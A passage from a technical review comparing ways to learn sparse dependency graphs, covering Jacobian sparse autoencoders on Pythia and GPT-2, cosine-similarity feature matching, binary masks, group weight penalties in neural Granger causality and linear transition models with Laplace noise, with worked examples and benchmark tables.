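| Layer | Average size of a pair's derivative | Standard deviation of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0009 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

The standard deviation is 20% to 30% of the average, so the derivative of a typical pair seems fairly stable even though the other active latents differ from token to token. The evidence is weak for rare pairs, because two or three values give a poor estimate of spread. The median pair was active together only three times in the Pythia-70m sample, twice for Pythia-160m and six times for Pythia-410m.

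### Cheaper substitutes

If each pair's derivative hardly varies, one number per pair is enough. Replacing the slopes $D$ with their averages $\bar D$ gives a fixed matrix,

$$\bar J = W_y^{\text{enc}}\,W_2\,\bar D\,W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec}},$$

now with all encoder rows and decoder columns included. An analyst can compute any row of it from the weights, without running text through the model beyond what it takes to average the slopes. This would make a finished JSAE easier to read but would save little during training, because $D$ is already the cheapest part of the exact formula.

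Near-linearity also makes it more plausible that a linear model with an L1 penalty on its coefficients could replace the Jacobian penalty and avoid computing derivatives. But Farnik and colleagues found a noticeably higher share of linear functions with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs. The Jacobian penalty therefore produces some of the linearity, and a method that drops it could not rely on the same degree of linearity.

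A commenter in the forum discussion proposed something simpler still: pair each feature with the most similar feature on the other side of the layer, and use this as a baseline. The comment seems to refer to the method of Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. The method compares the decoder columns of the two SAEs. With all columns scaled to length 1, the match for a feature with column $d$ is

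$$j = \arg\max_m \; d \cdot d'_m,$$

where $d'_m$ are the columns of the other SAE. The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. One matrix product gives the matches for all features and requires no text at all.

Laptev and colleagues tested such matches on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The matches linked features in a layer's output to earlier features, either in the previous layer's output or in the outputs of the MLP and attention. The researchers removed a matched earlier feature from the activations and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match was much more effective overall than removing a random one of the five closest, although the two did about equally well when the earlier feature came from an MLP or attention output. Similar directions are therefore some evidence of a causal link. Unlike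 these matches, JSAE edges run from an MLP's input to its output.

This difference matters because an MLP can take one concept as input and output another. The two features might then point in unrelated directions, and matching would miss the edge between them. Farnik's published pairs suggest that many of the strongest edges join latents with the same meaning, which favours the baseline, but two latents can respond to the same words and still have different decoder directions. A direct comparison would compute the closest matches for a trained JSAE pair and count how many of its large derivatives they recover. No such comparison appears to have been published.

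Evidence from related problems is mixed. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) tried cosine similarity between decoder columns but dropped it after unpromising early results. It also notes that the meaning of a direction may change from layer to layer. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reports that its method matches features more accurately than earlier methods, but a language model judged the matches by similarity, and two features can be similar without one affecting the other.

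Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They studied triples made up of a feature before a layer, a feature in that layer's MLP output, and a feature after the layer. For each candidate triple in Pythia-160M, they removed the MLP-output feature and counted the effect as strong if the final feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 triples with strong effects, the final feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with each of the other two. Even with a threshold of 0.4, matching by cosine similarity would miss 62.1% of them.

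High similarity was nevertheless good evidence of a link. When the MLP-output feature and the final feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the triples had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. But similarity below this threshold is poor evidence that there is no link. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, the threshold missed 53.6% of strong effects.

The study's implications for JSAEs are limited for two reasons. First, Droste and colleagues selected triples in which two features together predict the third better than their separate contributions would, which favours cases that a pairwise method handles badly. Second, their main test covers the step from the MLP's output to the activations after the layer. In a smaller experiment closer to a JSAE edge, they removed the feature before the layer and measured the effect on the MLP-output feature. The effect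 was strong for 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, but they did not report how many of these pairs cosine similarity would have found.

### An independent test

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested JSAEs by keeping only the strongest connections between two SAEs and measuring how far the language model's predictions moved from those of the original model. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of this difference plotted against the number of connections kept. A low score means that a few connections are enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

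The tiny language model had four layers and 216,000 parameters and was trained on Shakespeare. For each layer, Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs with twelve values of the coefficient and reported the one with the best SCALAR score. This procedure favours JSAEs. The scores below are in thousands.

| Layer | Ordinary TopK pair | Best JSAE pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | +600% |
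| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 | −25% |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 | −10% |
| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 | +14% |
| Sum | 348.1 | 344.0 | −1% |

The paper gives the overall improvement as 8.54%, but the layer scores in its appendix add up to an improvement of about 1%. That 1% improvement is smaller than the stated uncertainty of the score for layer 2 or layer 3 alone. On this evidence, JSAEs helped in the two middle layers and hurt in the outer two, with no clear gain overall.

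A second score explains part of this. It compares each reduced set of connections with the full pair of SAEs instead of the original model, so it excludes the SAEs' reconstruction error. In layer 2, the largest coefficient lowered this score from 102.7 to 9.5 but raised the main score from 156.9 to 402.7. The penalty made most connections dispensable, as intended, but the loss in reconstruction outweighed the benefit. The second score can also be low for a damaged pair, because removing connections changes little if the rebuilt activations contain little information. In layer 3, even this score was worse than the ordinary pair's at every coefficient.

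Results from such a small model are weak evidence about Pythia-410m, let alone about current language models. Fillingham and colleagues repeated part of their study on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but without JSAEs.

They tested their own alternative, the Staircase SAE, on GPT-2 Small. It needs no derivatives. Each layer's dictionary includes all the entries from earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same latent. Staircase SAEs improved on ordinary SAEs by 63% across whole transformer blocks, which contain attention as well as an MLP. The 63% is based on scores divided by the number of possible connections, which favours Staircase SAEs because a Staircase pair has many more of them. At the last block it has 20 times as many, so a score 2.3 times worse than the ordinary pair's becomes an 89% improvement. Without the division,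 Staircase SAEs were 29% worse across transformer blocks but 19% better across the smaller blocks that contain only the MLP, its normalisation and the skip connection.

### Beyond one GPT-2-style layer

A JSAE covers one MLP, and a language model has dozens, with other components in between. The easiest of these to include is the skip connection, which adds the MLP's input to its output. Fillingham and colleagues extended the closed form to

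$$J^{\text{active}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\left(I + W_2\,D\,W_1\,H\right)W_x^{\text{dec}},$$

where $H$ contains the slopes of a normalisation step before the MLP. They needed $H$ to be diagonal, so they replaced the usual step, LayerNorm, with a function that treats each coordinate separately. LayerNorm subtracts the average of all coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so every output depends on every input. They considered its Jacobian too large to compute repeatedly during training.

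This obstacle looks removable. For an activation with $d$ coordinates and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Jacobian of LayerNorm is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} - \frac{1}{d}\hat x\hat x^{\top}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned scales, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\hat x$ is the normalised activation. Multiplying $H$ by the $k$ active decoder columns takes a few operations per number, with no need to store $H$ itself. Attention is a harder problem because it connects tokens. For GPT-2 Small, Fillingham and colleagues put the full Jacobian of an attention layer at about 2.25 TB.

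The formula also has to change for newer models, most of which use gated MLPs. These multiply two functions of the input, $f(x) = W_2\left(\phi(W_g x) \odot W_u x\right)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. The product rule gives

$$J_f = W_2\left(D_1 W_g + D_2 W_u\right),$$

where the diagonal of $D_1$ is $\phi'(W_g x) \odot W_u x$ and that of $D_2$ is $\phi(W_g x)$. With the active encoder rows and decoder columns attached, this takes four matrix products instead of three. Farnik and colleagues were therefore right to expect an easy extension as far as computation goes.

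The derivatives may be less informative for gated MLPs. Even where $\phi$ is linear, each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, so an output latent can depend nonlinearly on an input latent. The 88% and 97.7% figures come from models without gates and may not carry over. A commenter in the forum discussion raised a related doubt, citing evidence that transcoders do less well on gated MLPs. A transcoder is a wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer, trained to imitate the original one. If gates let an MLP compute functions that are hard to describe sparsely, JSAEs might have the same difficulty. There appears to be no published test of JSAEs on a gated MLP.

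There is also no published comparison of the circuits that JSAEs and transcoders find, which another commenter requested. Farnik and colleagues argue that the two methods provide different information, since a transcoder latent indicates that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept, while a JSAE shows which input features an output feature depends on. They doubt that a meaningful quantitative comparison is possible yet. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which uses Jacobians for a different purpose in training SAEs, mentions JSAEs only as unrelated work.

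Sparser edges should help someone explain a model's behaviour, predict the effect of an intervention or find an error, but the published experiments don't test any of these uses, which is the largest gap in the work. When a commenter on the forum post wrote that the work would be much more compelling with a clear win on an interpretability measure or a striking example, its author agreed completely and blamed a shortage of engineering time.

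## Masks and penalties on weights

Masks and group penalties on first-layer weights remove an edge by keeping an input from reaching the network, so the network's output cannot depend on that input. Training therefore needs neither the Jacobian nor its derivatives.

### Soft masks and pruning

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, multiply each input by a learned number between 0 and 1. Their model, LEAP, uses reverse networks like IDOL's, which calculate the noise from the latents. With one lag, the network for latent $i$ is

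$$\hat\epsilon_{t,i} = r_i\left(\hat z_{t,i},\; m_{i1}\hat z_{t-1,1},\; \dots,\; m_{in}\hat z_{t-1,n}\right), \qquad m_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij}),$$

where training adjusts the numbers $\gamma_{ij}$. The loss includes the sum of the $m_{ij}$, which is an L1 penalty on the mask. With several lags, the same $m_{ij}$ multiplies latent $j$ at all of them, so the mask shows whether $j$ influences $i$ but not after what delay.

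The sigmoid never reaches zero, so a soft mask weakens an input without removing it. A small mask value also doesn't mean that the input's influence is weak. If $m_{ij}$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the weights that receive this input grow tenfold, the network computes the same function, but the penalty on $m_{ij}$ is a tenth as large. Only some other limit on the weights, such as weight decay, discourages this.

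After training, Yao and colleagues prune weak edges with LassoNet, a method for selecting a network's inputs that Lemhadri and colleagues published in 2021. LassoNet adds a direct linear connection with weight $\theta_j$ from each input $j$ to the output, and limits the magnitude of each first-layer weight from that input to a fixed multiple of $|\theta_j|$. An L1 penalty sets some $\theta_j$ to exactly zero, which forces the first-layer weights from those inputs to zero too.

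LEAP uses sparsity only to display the graph. Its identifiability theorem for nonlinear transitions relies on noise whose distribution changes between observed regimes, and it needs $2n + 1$ regimes for $n$ latents. The theorem for linear transitions relies on a family of non-Gaussian noise distributions. Once the latents are known, the conditional independences among them determine the delayed edges. The mask penalty could affect which latents the model learns because it is part of the training loss, but pruning happens too late to do so.

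### Binary masks and temperature

Lachapelle and colleagues make each switch random and binary. During training, $m_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $p_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij})$ and 0 otherwise. When $m_{ij}$ is 0, nothing passes through the switch, so larger weights cannot compensate. The expected number of edges is the sum of the $p_{ij}$, which changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so gradient descent can reduce it.

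The fit to the data is harder to differentiate because it depends on the sampled zeros and ones. The Gumbel-sigmoid method, the two-option case of the Gumbel-softmax estimator that Lachapelle and colleagues use, replaces each sample with a smooth function of $\gamma$ and a random number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$m = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\gamma + \log u - \log(1-u)}{T}\right).$$

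At any temperature $T$, $m$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\gamma)$. The temperature controls how close $m$ is to 0 or 1. For $\gamma = 1$, where this probability is 0.73, and a draw of $u = 0.3$, the values are:

| Temperature | Mask value $m$ | Derivative of $m$ with respect to $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

At a high temperature, most switches are partly open, and the network learns to use inputs that a binary mask would block. At a low temperature, the switches are nearly binary, but the derivative is almost zero for most draws and very large for a few, which makes the gradient noisy. A common compromise rounds $m$ to 0 or 1 when computing the output but uses the derivative of the unrounded value, which makes the gradient biased but less noisy.

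### From a penalty to a limit on edges

The 2021 method subtracted a multiple of the expected edge count from the training objective. The multiplier is hard to choose because it sets a price per edge in units of log-likelihood, and the number of edges this price produces varies between datasets. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, replaced the penalty with a constraint:

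$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\text{fit}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} \operatorname{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij}) \le \beta.$$

The bound $\beta$ limits the expected number of edges, $\sum p_{ij}$. To enforce it, training subtracts $\alpha\left(\sum p_{ij} - \beta\right)$ from the fit. While the expected number is above $\beta$, $\alpha$ rises, which increases the pressure to close switches. As soon as the expected number satisfies the bound, $\alpha$ returns to zero.

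Suppose that the learned latents in the two-variable system from the first section are already correct, $\beta$ is 3, and all four switches start almost fully open. The expected count is close to 4, so $\alpha$ rises and pushes all four probabilities down. Three of the inputs improve the predictions, which pushes their probabilities back up. The fourth input, from the second variable to the first, does not improve them, so its switch closes.

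The bound applies to the expected number of open switches, so six switches that are each open with probability one half would also satisfy a bound of three. Training to fit the data discourages this solution, because the network would have to predict without each of those inputs half the time.

Closing switches before the model has learned the latents could remove real edges. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien therefore start $\beta$ at the largest possible number of edges and lower it steadily over the first 150,000 of 300,000 training steps. They also found that starting with every switch almost certainly open helps.

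An analyst still has to choose the final $\beta$ without knowing the true number of edges. Lachapelle and colleagues tested unsupervised disentanglement ranking, which favours settings where separately trained models learn similar latents. To avoid overly sparse graphs, they excluded any with fewer edges than latents. On datasets that satisfied the graphical criterion, the ranking selected the setting with the most accurate graph in three of four cases.

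Masks avoid derivatives but still require a separate calculation for each output, because each output has its own mask and so its own version of the input. A shared network would have to run $n$ times, as many passes as an exact Jacobian takes, though without second derivatives. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien instead give each latent its own network, with five layers of 512 units. This takes about 11 million weights in total for ten latents. The same design would need about 490 billion for 30,000 latents, mostly in the networks' first layers.

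### Simulations with masks

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the constrained method on simulated data with 10 latents and 20 observed coordinates. In one group of datasets, ten observed actions influence the latents. In the other, the latents influence one another over time, and each latent always influences its own next value. They drew the remaining edges at random and set $\beta$ to the true number of edges. The table gives average MCCs, and "wrong edges" is the percentage of possible edges that the constrained model misclassified.

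| Chance of each edge | Actions: no limit | Actions: limit | Actions: wrong edges | Time: no limit | Time: limit | Time: wrong edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.99 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 27% |

These gains are far larger than the 0.01 difference that Li and colleagues measured when they removed IDOL's Jacobian penalty, but the two experiments do not show whether masks work better than Jacobian penalties. Lachapelle's data have Gaussian noise of constant variance, so recovering the latents depends on sparsity. In IDOL's data, changes in the noise may already have been enough to identify the latents.

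The result for the sparsest action graphs is weak because some latents are not influenced by any of the ten actions, and nothing distinguishes those latents from one another. When each possible edge has a 10% chance of being present, this affects about a third of the latents. With 90% of the possible edges, the graph has little sparsity to exploit, and the constraint lowered the MCC from 0.63 to 0.60.

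The temporal result at 40% has a different cause. Nearly all of those graphs satisfy the graphical criterion, so full recovery is possible in theory, but the method got 27% of the edges wrong. The standard deviation of the MCC across runs was 0.16, against 0.02 without the constraint. The main difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right graph by gradient descent. The simulations also favoured the method, which had the correct number of latents and edges and the right type of noise.

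When the influences varied too little to meet the theorem's assumptions, the constraint still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 with actions, but it did not improve on 0.62 with temporal data. On the temporal data, SlowVAE, which doesn't use this kind of sparsity, reached 0.71 with the settings that maximised its MCC.

MCC is too strict for graphs that allow only partial disentanglement, because the theory predicts that some latents will stay mixed. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien introduced a score that measures how well linear regression predicts each true latent from only the learned latents that the theory allows it to depend on. On one temporal graph, the constraint raised this score from 0.70 to 1.00, so the remaining mixing was of the kind the theory predicts.

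### Masked decoders

The same kind of switch can control a decoder's inputs. Moran and colleagues take this approach in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2022), which Lachapelle and colleagues list among the methods that achieve disentanglement by restricting the decoder. Each observed coordinate $x_j$ has its own vector of learned weights $w_j$, and the model is

$$x_j = g_j(w_j \odot z) + \text{noise}.$$

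A prior on the weights pushes most of them towards zero. In text data, for example, each word might depend on only a few topics.

Moran and colleagues' identifiability result relies on anchor features, observed coordinates that depend on a single latent. Requiring anchor features is more demanding than requiring structural sparsity. In the earlier example with three observations and three latents, every observation depends on two latents, so structural sparsity holds but there are no anchor features. A masked decoder also cannot represent the local sparsity that JL1-VAE exploits in the images of moving dots, because all the switches would have to stay on.

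### Group penalties on first-layer weights

Penalising individual weights throughout a network only weakly constrains its dependency graph. But if all the first-layer weights from an input are zero, that input cannot affect the output, whatever the later layers do.

Neural Granger causality uses this property for observed time series. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the data already provides. As Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, describe it, the standard method of Tank and colleagues trains a separate network to predict each series and penalises its first-layer weights in groups. A simple version of the penalty is

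$$\lambda \sum_j \|W_{\cdot j}\|_2,$$

where $W_{\cdot j}$ contains all the first-layer weights from series $j$, at every lag. The norm is not squared, and this is what produces exact zeros. After each ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the method applies

$$W_{\cdot j} \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{\|W_{\cdot j}\|_2}\right) W_{\cdot j}.$$

With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the group (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, shrinks to (0.24, 0.32). The group (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, becomes zero, and this removes the edge.

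Each output needs its own network because setting an input series' group of weights to zero in a shared network would cut that series off from every output. As with a soft mask, training can lower a group penalty without removing any dependence, by shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging the later ones. Penalizing the later layers as well can limit this.

### A closed mask and a zero derivative

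Consider a system in which the next value of one latent is the product of two others:

$$z_2' = z_1 z_3, \qquad \frac{\partial z_2'}{\partial z_1} = z_3.$$

Raising $z_1$ by 1 raises $z_2'$ by 2 when $z_3 = 2$, but changing $z_1$ has no effect on $z_2'$ when $z_3 = 0$. The edge from $z_1$ to $z_2'$ therefore exists, but an analyst who computed the Jacobian only at states where $z_3 = 0$ would miss it, because the derivative is zero there.

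Closing the mask on $z_1$ makes the derivative zero at every state, including those with $z_3 = 2$. The model can then use only $z_3$ to predict $z_2'$. If $z_1$ has mean zero and is independent of $z_3$, the best prediction is always zero, which explains none of the variation in $z_2'$. The mask therefore stays open, because closing it would worsen the fit to the data.

The two penalties also weight this edge differently. If $|z_3|$ averages 0.1 over the data, the edge from $z_1$ adds 0.1 to the average L1 norm of the Jacobian, as much as a constant linear influence of 0.1 would. An edge count increases by 1 in either case. The count corresponds more closely to the theorems, but it is no lower for an influence that is absent most of the time. For example, when two balls collide, each affects the other's motion only at the moment of impact. A Jacobian penalty is lower if the model's derivatives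 for this interaction are zero the rest of the time, while a single mask for the whole dataset must allow the interaction at every time step.

### Jacobian penalties against sparse weights

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses observed variables, so it tests how well a method finds edges but not whether it finds the right latents. Zhou and colleagues' method, JRNGC, predicts all the series with one shared network and penalises the Jacobian from past values to predictions. One version penalises its L1 norm, and a faster one penalises its squared Frobenius norm, estimated with random projections. They compared both with cMLP, a version of Tank and colleagues' method, and with JGC, which also trains with sparse weights but reads the graph from the Jacobian afterwards.

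The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are high when a method ranks the true edges above the false ones. The first dataset is a linear autoregression with up to 600 time steps. The second is Lorenz-96, a chaotic model of atmospheric circulation, in its harder setting. The third consists of simulated brain scans with 15 regions and 200 time steps.

| Dataset | Variables | cMLP | JGC | JRNGC, L1 | JRNGC, Frobenius |
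|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 100 | 0.851 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Lorenz-96 | 10 | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.989 |
| Simulated brain scans | 15 | 0.726 | 0.536 | 0.707 | 0.749 |

JRNGC has or ties for the best score on all three, but not always with the same norm. JGC's perfect score on the linear data shows that sparse weights during training can be enough for that data if the analyst measures the Jacobian at the end.

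The Frobenius version does better here than the earlier argument against it might suggest. That argument concerned latents, whose axes the model has to find, but the variables here are observed, so their axes are fixed. The scores also depend only on the ranking of the edges, so the method does not need exact zeros.

To draw a graph, Zhou and colleagues need a threshold on the derivatives. To set it, they create surrogate datasets by shifting the series relative to one another, which breaks the links between them, and retrain the model on each to see how large the derivatives become by chance. They used 50 surrogates for the ten-variable linear data. A group penalty, by contrast, can produce exact zeros in a single training run.

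Results vary more on real or realistic data. On the three CausalTime benchmark datasets, the Frobenius version had an area under the ROC curve between 0.73 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for neural Granger causality. Another method, CUTS+, did better on the medical dataset, scoring 0.82 against the Frobenius version's 0.75. On DREAM-3, a set of simulated gene networks with 100 genes and 966 time points, the Frobenius version scored 0.56 to 0.68 and cMLP scored 0.51 to 0.64, which is too low for either to be of much practical use.

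Zhou and colleagues claim that JRNGC is simpler and scales better. Their figures for the linear data with 100 variables support this only in part:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 11,030,100 | 0.217 |
| JGC | 5,870,000 | 2.333 |
| JRNGC, L1 | 110,300 | 9.799 |
| JRNGC, Frobenius | 110,300 | 0.033 |

With a hundred variables, JRNGC has a hundredth of cMLP's parameters because cMLP uses a hundred networks, each almost exactly the size of JRNGC's single one. But the L1 version of JRNGC takes 45 times as long per epoch as cMLP. With ten variables, the two took about the same time, 0.032 and 0.028 seconds, so the L1 version's time grows much faster with the number of variables. Only the Frobenius version is both smaller and faster than cMLP.

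The choice of network also complicates the comparison. The tuned JRNGC models for the linear data and the brain scans have no residual layers, which are the nonlinear part of the network in Zhou and colleagues' formula. If the code matches the formula, both models are linear, and the L1 version penalises the coefficients of a linear autoregression. The Jacobian penalty clearly improves these models. Without it, the Frobenius version's score on the brain scans falls from 0.749 to 0.266. But if the models are linear, an analyst could apply the same penalty directly to their coefficients.

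Lorenz-96 is a better test of the penalty in a nonlinear network. Adding the Frobenius penalty to a network with five residual layers raised the score from 0.959 to 0.989. Zhou and colleagues also added the penalty to an LSTM, a recurrent network, and the score rose from 0.539 to 0.929. An LSTM with sparse input weights, trained separately for each variable, scored 0.854. On this evidence, a Jacobian penalty is a good alternative to sparse weights for keeping a single network shared across variables, at least with ten variables.

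### Edges that depend on the state

A mask can vary with the state. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends mechanism sparsity to the parameters of physical systems, such as masses and damping coefficients, and lets the edges change as the system moves. In this setting, the state is observed and the latents are the parameters, which stay fixed along each trajectory but differ between trajectories. An encoder infers the parameters from a trajectory, and a decoder uses them to predict each next state.

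For a single global graph, the theorem has premises like those of Lachapelle and colleagues, including that a derivative varies enough. The graphical criterion is simpler because the parameters influence the state but nothing influences them. It requires that no parameter influence everything that another parameter influences.

One of the test systems violates this criterion. In it, a particle moves in two dimensions with separate damping coefficients, $c_x$ and $c_y$, and a spring of strength $k$ pulls it towards the origin. Because $k$ affects motion in both directions, it influences everything $c_x$ influences. A model could learn $c_x + k$ in place of $c_x$ without adding an edge, since the horizontal motion already depends on $k$.

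But near the origin the spring goes slack, and the true horizontal motion depends on $c_x$ alone. The mixed model needs an extra edge there to subtract $k$ from $c_x + k$, so counting edges separately in each region rules it out. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that, given the other premises, a parameter is identifiable unless some other parameter influences, in every region, everything the first influences.

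The regions must be more than isolated points or surfaces. In the product example, the influence of $z_1$ disappears only on the surface $z_3 = 0$, so a state-dependent graph would keep the edge too. The slack spring, by contrast, has no influence throughout a whole region.

To learn such graphs, Baumgartner and colleagues use SPARTAN, a transformer whose masks depend on the current state. Each layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, which represent the parameters and the parts of the system, and opens the connection with a probability equal to the sigmoid of that score. An input can also reach an output indirectly through several layers. If $A^l$ is the binary mask in layer $l$, the entries of

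$$\bar A = \prod_{l} (A^l + I)$$

count the paths from each token to each other token, and training minimises their sum. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the skip connections.

Training reverses the earlier constraint by minimizing the number of paths while keeping the prediction loss, together with the other training losses, below a chosen level. The analyst therefore chooses how accurate the model should be, which is often easier to judge than how many edges it should have. However, if the target is too loose, the model can drop weak but real edges.

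The experiments covered four simulated systems, with eight random seeds each. SPARTAN and VCD, a model with one global mask, both had MCCs close to 1 on the two systems that satisfy the global criterion. On the particle with the slack spring and on a system of five colliding balls, only SPARTAN recovered the parameters consistently. All the models predicted about equally well, so you could not tell from prediction error which had found the right parameters.

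The particle experiment is clearer evidence for state-dependent edges than the colliding balls, where a transformer with no sparsity penalty also scored highly. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute that score to the fact that attention tends to concentrate on a few inputs. VCD uses an ordinary MLP, so some of SPARTAN's advantage over it on the colliding balls may come from using a transformer.

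## Linear transition models with an L1 penalty

If a transition is linear, a single coefficient per edge serves as the mask, the weight and the derivative. Song and colleagues use linear transitions in their model of language-model activations, so they don't need to calculate a Jacobian or use a separate network for each latent.

### The model and its loss

Write $W$ for a linear decoder. With several lags, the model is

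$$x_t = W z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The matrix $B_\tau$ holds the influences from $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ holds the influences within a token. Training uses a linear encoder to estimate the latents and then solves for the noise:

$$\hat\varepsilon_t = \hat z_t - \hat M \hat z_t - \sum_{\tau} \hat B_\tau \hat z_{t-\tau}.$$

The loss has three terms,

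$$\|x_t - \hat x_t\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\hat\varepsilon_t\|_1 + \beta\Big(\sum_\tau \|\hat B_\tau\|_1 + \|\hat M\|_1\Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The second is, up to a constant, the negative log-density of independent Laplace noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\varepsilon|}$. The third is the sparsity penalty.

The derivative of $\hat\varepsilon_t$ with respect to $\hat z_{t-\tau}$ is $-\hat B_\tau$ at every data point, so the program can compute the penalty by summing over the coefficients it already stores. The penalty's gradient with respect to a non-zero coefficient is $\beta$ or $-\beta$. The program evaluates the penalty once per training step instead of once per example, and it doesn't need second derivatives.

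As printed, the loss does not fix the scale of the latents. Halving every latent and doubling the decoder's entries leaves the reconstruction and $B$ unchanged but halves the noise term. Weight decay, which Song and colleagues also use, discourages this rescaling.

### Why the noise is Laplace

IDOL assumes Gaussian noise. Song and colleagues replace this assumption because independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation, so in a linear model it provides no information about the axes. Sparsity may not be enough to identify the axes either. The earlier two-variable system and its rotated version, in which the direction of influence is reversed, both have three edges and an L1 norm of 1.6, so they can't be distinguished when the noise is Gaussian.

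Laplace noise does. For two independent Laplace variables of scale 1 and positive $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|a\varepsilon_1 + b\varepsilon_2| = \frac{a^2 + ab + b^2}{a+b}.$$

At the true axes, the expected noise term is 1 + 1 = 2. The rotation that produces the twin uses the weights $3/\sqrt{13}$ and $2/\sqrt{13}$, which give 1.054 for each learned noise value and 2.11 in total. The noise term therefore favours the true system, while the edge count and the L1 penalty are the same for both systems.

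This depends on the real noise having a sharp peak and heavy tails, as the Laplace distribution does. If the noise were uniform between −1 and 1, the same loss would be 1.00 at the true axes and 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so training would favour the blended latents. Heavy tails are a reasonable guess for SAE latents, which are zero at most tokens and occasionally large.

### What Proposition 1 adds

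The nonlinear theorem of Li and colleagues recovers each latent up to a separate transformation, so a learned latent might be the cube of a true one. Proposition 1 of Song and colleagues adds linearity to that theorem's premises. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the map from learned to true latents is linear too, and a linear map that acts on each coordinate separately can only rescale the coordinates. The coefficients in $B$ are then determined up to the units of the latents.

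The proposition also inherits the premise of sufficient variability, which cannot hold with the single lag that the proposition assumes. The premise concerns the distribution of $z_{t-1}$, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ given $z_{t-2}$, and requires changes in $z_{t-2}$ to produce as many linearly independent vectors of derivatives as each vector has entries. With one lag, $z_{t-2}$ affects $z_t$ only through $z_{t-1}$, so every entry that pairs $z_t$ with $z_{t-2}$ is zero, and there cannot be that many independent vectors. This argument does not use linearity, so it also applies to the nonlinear theorem with one lag.

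A one-step window avoids these zeros but still fails when the transition is linear. All the entries are then fixed combinations of $2n$ numbers, the second and third derivatives of the $n$ noise log-densities, but the condition requires $2n$ independent vectors plus one for each instantaneous edge. Laplace noise also violates the smoothness assumption, because its density has a kink at zero.

A system that fails a sufficient condition may still be identifiable, but a small example shows that sparsity can choose the wrong linear model. Take the two-variable system again and let the second variable also receive 0.5 times the present value of the first. Now define $w = z_2 - 0.5\,z_1$ and use $w$ in place of $z_2$:

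$$w_t = 0.55\,z_{t-1,1} + 0.3\,w_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{t,2}.$$

| Latents | Delayed coefficients | Instantaneous coefficient | Edges | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ (true) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.10 |
| $z_1, w$ | 0.9, 0.55, 0.3 | none | 3 | 1.75 |

The two models have identical noise values, and a linear decoder can absorb the change of variables, so both fit any data equally well. The wrong model has fewer edges and a smaller L1 norm.

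The same substitution works for any model of this form. Replacing $z$ with $(I-M)z$ removes every instantaneous edge and turns each $B_\tau$ into $B_\tau(I-M)^{-1}$. If the noise is non-Gaussian, we can identify the noise terms and the direction in which each one moves the observation, but not how to divide that direction between the decoder and $M$. With a sparsity penalty, an instantaneous edge remains only if removing it would increase the penalty on the delayed matrices enough. Sparse latents may help, since $w$ is non-zero whenever either original variable is, and TopK limits how often $w$ can be non-zero.

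### Simulations

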